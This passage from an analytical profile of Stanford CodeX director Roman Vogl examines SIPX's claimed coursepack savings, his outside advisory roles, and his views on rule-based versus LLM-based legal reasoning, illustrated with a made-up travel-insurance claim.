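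The 2012 white paper does describe a method. Its authors took a class's reading list and compared what students would have paid copyright owners under the usual process with what they paid through SIPX. They give figures for three classes from spring 2011:

| Class | Royalties per student, usual process | Royalties per student, SIPX | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | $44.87 | $0 | 100% |
| Psychology | $42.34 | $36.55 | 14% |
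| Physics | $29.63 | $2.88 | 90% |

Savings varied this much because they depended on how many of the readings were free or already paid for. The physics comparison is partly hypothetical because that class used only SIPX, so the team worked out the usual cost from price quotes. The white paper also gives a range of 4% to 78% for royalty savings in its pilot courses, which doesn't match two of the three classes in its table.

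SIPX saved an average of about $30 per coursepack, or 35%, in the ten courses that had used it by June 2012. The team multiplied the $30 by the 24,000 coursepacks that Stanford produced each year to get a possible annual saving of $720,000. Ten courses are a small sample for that estimate, especially since nothing suggests that the team picked them to be typical.

A year after the sale, ProQuest (2016) raised the reported average saving from 35% to 39% and estimated total savings of $5.9 million, using data from more than 25 institutions. However, it now compared SIPX with textbooks and other traditional course materials costing $150 on average. On that basis, a class that replaced a textbook with a few articles would count as a large saving, even if SIPX had not made the articles cheaper. The increase therefore doesn't show that the service had improved.

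### His other companies and the question of outside interests

SIPX was not Vogl's only company. He also co-founded Vator.tv, a business social network that turned its members' contributions into news and data, and was its "CFOO", presumably a combined finance and operations chief. He is a co-founder and board member of Merico, which measures the work of software engineers. His Stanford staff page also lists him as a venture partner at Antiportfolio Ventures and a former director of McCain, a traffic technology company. (Venture partners usually help an investment firm find and advise companies without being full partners in it.)

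His advisory work is closer to his job at CodeX. The staff page names Lawgood, MontaraAI, Midpage.ai, Clairvolex and LogicalHealth among the young legal technology and legal AI companies that he advises. The biography published with the Bues interview in 2016 listed four others: AdviseHub, IPNexus, LegalForce and LiTIQ.

Vogl's influence over CodeX's projects, his contacts with its affiliates and his students' project work could all be valuable to a start-up. If he advises one, he may have a reason to favor it, and its competitors may hesitate to show him their plans. His biographies don't mention whether he receives pay or shares for the advice. There is no sign that he has favored any of these companies, and advising them also lets him learn what the industry needs.

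Research and business overlapped in the 2012 SIPX white paper. CodeX published it as research, but it ends with a section on how other universities could adopt the product. The paper mentions that SIPX had become a company but identifies Vogl and Lee by their CodeX affiliation rather than as co-founders.

The public statements about CodeX and start-ups don't establish how Vogl should handle his own interests. Stanford's equity rule applies to the university's shares, and Vogl's statement that CodeX doesn't invest in companies is about the center. CodeX also states that it does not endorse the projects of its non-residential fellows, but Vogl isn't one of them.

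American universities commonly ask staff for confidential reports on their outside interests, so Vogl may well have an arrangement with Stanford that outsiders can't see. His staff page doesn't describe one, but it names the companies, so anyone who brings an idea to CodeX can check whether he advises a competitor.

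## What Vogl has said about computable law and AI

For about a decade, Vogl has expected software to change legal work a great deal without replacing lawyers any time soon. ChatGPT surprised him when it came out in late 2022, but he still doesn't trust large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to answer legal questions on their own. He thinks they have made CodeX's older approach, based on explicit rules, more important. He gave most of these views in short interviews and rarely argued them at length.

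### From a list of start-ups to ChatGPT

Vogl reviewed the field in *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology* (2016), an essay for Stanford Law School. Some people then expected AI to make lawyers obsolete soon, others expected slow change at first and eventual displacement, and skeptics thought the new tools would amount to better typewriters. Vogl wrote that the truth was probably "somewhere in between" and that there was very little data to go on. CodeX had therefore built the LegalTech Index, an open database of more than 550 companies. The index could show which markets were crowded, such as legal research and contract management, but not whether the products worked or how many lawyers used them.

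The essay uses a three-stage scheme from Oliver Goodenough, a law professor affiliated with CodeX. In the first stage, technology helps people within the legal system; in the second, it replaces some of them; and in the third, it redesigns the system, possibly without lawyers at the center. Vogl called the third stage the most serious threat to lawyers, but also a chance to give people affordable and immediate access to the law. He was less enthusiastic about blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and said the field had yet to produce uses that solved a legal problem.

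A few months later he gave Li his best-known description of computational law, "the TurboTax approach to the law". (Legal Talk Network dates the podcast version to March 8, 2017.) TurboTax is an American program that asks taxpayers questions and fills in their returns. Its users don't have to read the tax code because someone has already turned it into questions and calculations. In the same interview, Vogl admitted that life in Silicon Valley could distort his view. In talking to law firms, he saw incremental change at best, and "a bit of a disconnect" between the talk of disruption and what was happening.

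He was still skeptical in 2019. In Stanford Law School's *Talking Tech with CodeX*, he recalled that IBM's general counsel had predicted that Watson, the company's AI system, would pass the bar exam in two years, and added, "That was four years ago." That August he told Legal Tech Monitor that there was "currently little evidence" of AI disrupting the market for legal services, although he expected the products then arriving to change that market dramatically.

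His caution was reasonable at the time, but AI passed the bar exam not long after. LLMs have since passed a growing range of lawyers' qualifying exams, as Janeček and Sartor (2026) note in *Legal interpretation and AI*. Vogl's argument didn't depend much on the exam, though. He thought lawyers' real advantage was knowing a client's industry and finding creative solutions, and he called a "robolawyer" with those skills "mostly unrealistic hype at this point".

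Vogl then edited the *Research Handbook on Big Data Law* (2021) and wrote its eight-page introduction. Most of its 25 chapters deal with statistical methods and their uses, such as predicting Supreme Court decisions or assessing the risk posed by criminal defendants. Two chapters are about explaining how AI systems reach their results, and one is about certifying such systems. The contributors' opinions aren't his, but the selection suggests that he took explainability seriously before ChatGPT. Rules get less space. The main chapter on them, Zheng and Verheij's *Rules, cases and arguments in artificial intelligence and law* (2021), uses Dutch tort law to compare reasoning from rules, from past cases and from competing arguments.

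In June 2025 Vogl told Seyfarth that the progress of OpenAI's models up to GPT-3.5 had been "just astounding" and had surprised most people at CodeX. He said legal technology had suddenly become a topic for top executives. But he called the hype "problematic in some regards" because LLMs sometimes make things up. He saw "new importance" in rule-based systems, which are deterministic, so the same facts always produce the same answer.

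Since CodeX has specialized in such systems from the start, this conclusion suits its director. But he also advises companies that sell legal AI, and complaints about hype don't help their sales. By April 2026, when Stanford Law School quoted him on that year's FutureLaw conference, he was speaking of "the enormous AI-driven transformation of the law". His view of how fast AI is arriving has changed more than his view of how lawyers should use it.

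### One insurance claim, decided three ways

A made-up travel policy shows the technical difference. The insurer reimburses a purchase if:

1. the traveler's checked bag arrived at least 12 hours late,
2. the traveler reported the missing bag to the airline within 24 hours of landing, and
3. the purchase was essential.

A woman's bag arrives 40 hours late. She buys a toothbrush on the first evening but doesn't report the missing bag until 30 hours after landing.

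For a rule-based system, a programmer writes the clause as "pay IF delay ≥ 12 AND report ≤ 24 AND essential = yes". Someone then enters 40, 30 and yes. The first test succeeds, but the second fails because 30 is more than 24, and the program refuses the claim because AND requires all three tests to succeed. It can print that she reported the loss after 30 hours and that the limit was 24. This explanation is a record of the calculation, so anyone who disputes the result can look for a wrong number or a wrong rule. However, the program can't read her email, and a person has to enter that a toothbrush is essential.

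An LLM takes the policy and her email as they are and writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned in training. A current model would almost certainly get this claim right and could give the same explanation as the program. But that explanation is also generated text, and it may not match how the model reached its decision. The model might also decide differently if she had worded her email another way. These problems matter more when a policy is long and full of exceptions, or when an insurer handles 100,000 claims and a 1 percent error rate means 1,000 wrong decisions.

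In a neuro-symbolic system, an LLM drafts the rules from the policy, and a lawyer checks them once. When a claim comes in, the LLM extracts the facts from the email and the rule program applies the clause to them. The weak point is the LLM's translation of the text. If the claimant wrote that she "told the desk the next evening" and the model recorded 20 hours, the program would approve the claim and give a clear but wrong explanation. The 20 would be on record, though, so someone could check it against the email. Vogl told Seyfarth that a CodeX research group was studying how rules and knowledge graphs, which are structured maps of how things relate, could guide LLMs in this way.

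Researchers have tried this on real insurance terms. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven LLMs on a simplified hospital policy. The researchers asked each model directly whether the policy covered nine claims, then had the models translate the policy and the claims into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They checked the translations by hand with the help of a Prolog interpreter. Nine claims are too few to measure reliability, and newer models outperform all seven. More recent work includes *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), also on insurance, and *Know Your Limits* (2026), which examines how faithful LLMs are when they solve legal problems themselves and when they translate them into logic, the step that neuro-symbolic systems depend on.

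### Why lawyers have to give reasons

Vogl's main argument against relying on LLMs alone is about responsibility. He told Seyfarth that clients pay lawyers partly for explanations, and that a lawyer must be able to cite the reasons and the law behind a decision. "The buck stops with the lawyer," he said, and lawyers will take that risk only if they can explain their reasoning.

This argument is partly persuasive. A lawyer whose only reason for telling a client to reject a settlement is that software recommended it cannot check the advice or defend it if it goes wrong. But Vogl moves between two kinds of explanation. One is a legal justification, which shows how a clause, read in light of a case, leads to a result. The other is an account of how the machine arrived at its output, which he says nobody can fully give for deep learning.

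Lawyers need the first kind and can often do without the second. A partner who receives a memo from a junior colleague doesn't know what went on in the colleague's head either, but can read the cited cases and decide whether the argument holds. A lawyer can check an LLM's memo the same way, so Vogl's argument doesn't rule out LLMs for work that a lawyer will check. His argument is much stronger when nobody will check the work, as when an insurer settles thousands of small claims automatically. A rule-based program then has an advantage, because a lawyer can inspect the rules before anyone uses them.

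### Whoever writes the code interprets the law

Another traveler meets the first two conditions of the policy and buys a dark suit for a funeral the next morning. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the suit was essential, but a programmer who defines "essential" has decided that question in advance.

Janeček and Sartor describe two ways of handling such terms. The system can ask the person handling the case whether the term applies, or the engineer can write a definition into the rules beforehand. If the definition of "essential" covers only toiletries, underwear and medicine, the program will refuse the suit every time, and a claims handler who would have paid for it no longer gets to decide. This moves "interpretive power" from the person deciding the case to the person building the system. In their own example, a park bans vehicles and an engineer adds a rule that bicycles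 are vehicles. The ban then covers a small child's bike, and a park official can't easily let the child in unless the system also has a way to grant exceptions.

Even the word "and" can be ambiguous. Janeček and Sartor cite earlier research on the sentence "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply". Anyone who codes it has to decide whether it requires both degrees or just one.

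The objection is especially strong for insurance, where the company that drafts the policy would usually write the code too. American courts generally read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor. A program that applied the insurer's definition could remove that protection for everyone who doesn't go to court. The objection is much weaker when two companies negotiate a contract and agree on the definitions. It is also much weaker for deadlines and income thresholds, which is why tax software is such a good example for Vogl's argument.

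Soh, a law professor in Singapore, gives a neuro-symbolic reply in *Computational Law in the Digital Age* (2025). He accepts that something gets lost when law becomes code, but compares the code to a map, which is useful even though it leaves things out. He also points out that Love and Genesereth, in an early paper on computational law, recommended it for areas where vague terms are manageable. For other areas, he suggests that a machine learning model could use past cases to estimate, say, whether a company made "reasonable efforts". He does not want the model to replace legal experts, but developers could work with its estimate while the experts considered the question properly.

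LLMs can also lay out competing interpretations. When Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT whether the park's ban covered bicycles, it answered that this depended on the rule's purpose. The aim of protecting pedestrians was a reason to include bicycles, while the aim of reducing noise and fumes made their inclusion less likely. Argumentation systems, an older line of research, can store conflicting interpretations and determine which one prevails, provided someone has ranked the arguments by strength.

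A travel insurer could combine these methods by using rules to check the hours, an LLM to draft the arguments for and against the suit, and a person to decide. This answers much of the objection, but only because a person still makes the decision. If the LLM decided instead, it would interpret "essential" using a definition nobody can look up, which is arguably worse than leaving the interpretation to the programmer.

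Researchers are already applying the approach to less clear-cut areas of law. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies it to a Dutch insolvency rule for undoing transactions that harmed creditors, and *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) applies it to adjudication, with an emphasis on making decisions easy to audit.

Vogl doesn't address the objection directly in his interviews, but he partly answers it. In Fast Company's *Don’t Call Me A Lawyer* (2019), he said that legal engineers must work out how far to automate a client's matter and when to hand it over to a person. He told ROSS Intelligence that future systems would detect when a case needed a lawyer. That is harder than it sounds, because a program with a fixed list of essential items would refuse the funeral suit without flagging the case as difficult.

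### Are LLMs right about 80 percent of the time?

Vogl told Seyfarth that rule-based systems give reliable answers, unlike LLMs, which he described as "like, 80% sometimes it's correct". He was speaking loosely and cited no study, and the figure would still be hard to check. Stanford Law School's *Law, Disrupted* (2026) quotes a forthcoming article by Daniel Ho, Julian Nyarko and others, who find "little public information about the performance of commonly used legal AI systems". Testing is expensive because lawyers have to grade the answers, and vendors often don't publish their data.

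Lawyers also disagree about what a good answer is. Nyarko and Megan Ma asked 12 experienced attorneys to find the problems in a dozen contracts. All 12 thought the contracts were bad, but their reasons did not overlap at all. A score for contract review therefore depends heavily on who does the grading. (This is also awkward for rule-based systems, since it is unclear whose view of a contract the engineer should code.)

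Leodex's *Stanford Study*, a news item about another Stanford experiment, reports in its headline that AI outperformed law professors "75%" in contract reasoning. If that is the share of comparisons the AI won, it doesn't measure how often the AI was right. It does suggest that dismissing LLMs as "80 percent correct" would be misleading, because human experts make mistakes too. Leodex adds that invented citations remain a concern, though perhaps a smaller one in contract interpretation. Vogl's broader point, that LLMs sometimes make things up and that this is dangerous in law, doesn't depend on the number.

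### Access to justice, jobs and regulation

Vogl has long hoped that technology will help people who can't afford a lawyer. He told Legal Tech Monitor that it would increasingly bring legal information and solutions to the people who have had the most trouble getting them, and he told ROSS Intelligence that easier access to legal data would encourage more innovation. In Fast Company he described companies that take on small consumer claims, a market that lawyers had mostly ignored. These companies lose money on every failed case, so they use machine learning to pick cases they are likely to win. That helps people with strong, predictable claims, but someone with a weak or unusual claim might still find nobody to take it.

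Vogl prefers to discuss automation in terms of tasks rather than jobs. Citing a McKinsey study in *Talking Tech with CodeX*, he said that software could already do a lawyer's data processing easily, but that managing the people involved in a case was very hard to automate. He expects law firms to become more like management consultancies, offering subscription services and employing legal engineers. He told Fast Company that about 80 percent of lawyers need to become better users of technology and that the other 20 percent will build it.

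He also argues that people will always have disputes and need humans to resolve them. But we can't infer from this how many lawyers there will be. In a 2016 essay summarizing Goodenough, Vogl wrote that machine learning was eliminating document review jobs, so automating a task can eliminate a job. Crosby, an AI-based law firm launched in 2024, says it reviews contracts in under an hour with lawyers checking the work. This fits Vogl's prediction that lawyers will stay involved, but there could still be fewer of them unless lower prices bring in enough new clients.

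He has said less about regulation. During the boom in initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raised money by selling digital tokens, he told ROSS Intelligence that the market seemed "a bit like the wild west" and that he understood why regulators were taking an interest. He also wanted to encourage innovation that benefits society and avoid innovation that might do more harm than good. His 2016 essay lists non-lawyer ownership of law firms among the ideas from that year's FutureLaw conference, but it is unclear whether he supports it. His Stanford colleague Nora Freeman Engstrom wants to relax the rules that make it a crime for software to give legal assistance. Vogl takes no position on those rules in his essay or interviews, although they could hinder a TurboTax for law.

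In the same essay and interviews, he says nothing about catastrophic risks from AI or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and he doesn't discuss AI liability law. His remark about where the buck stops comes closest to liability, but he doesn't say whether a software company should share the cost when a lawyer relies on its product and the advice is wrong. He may have addressed these subjects elsewhere.
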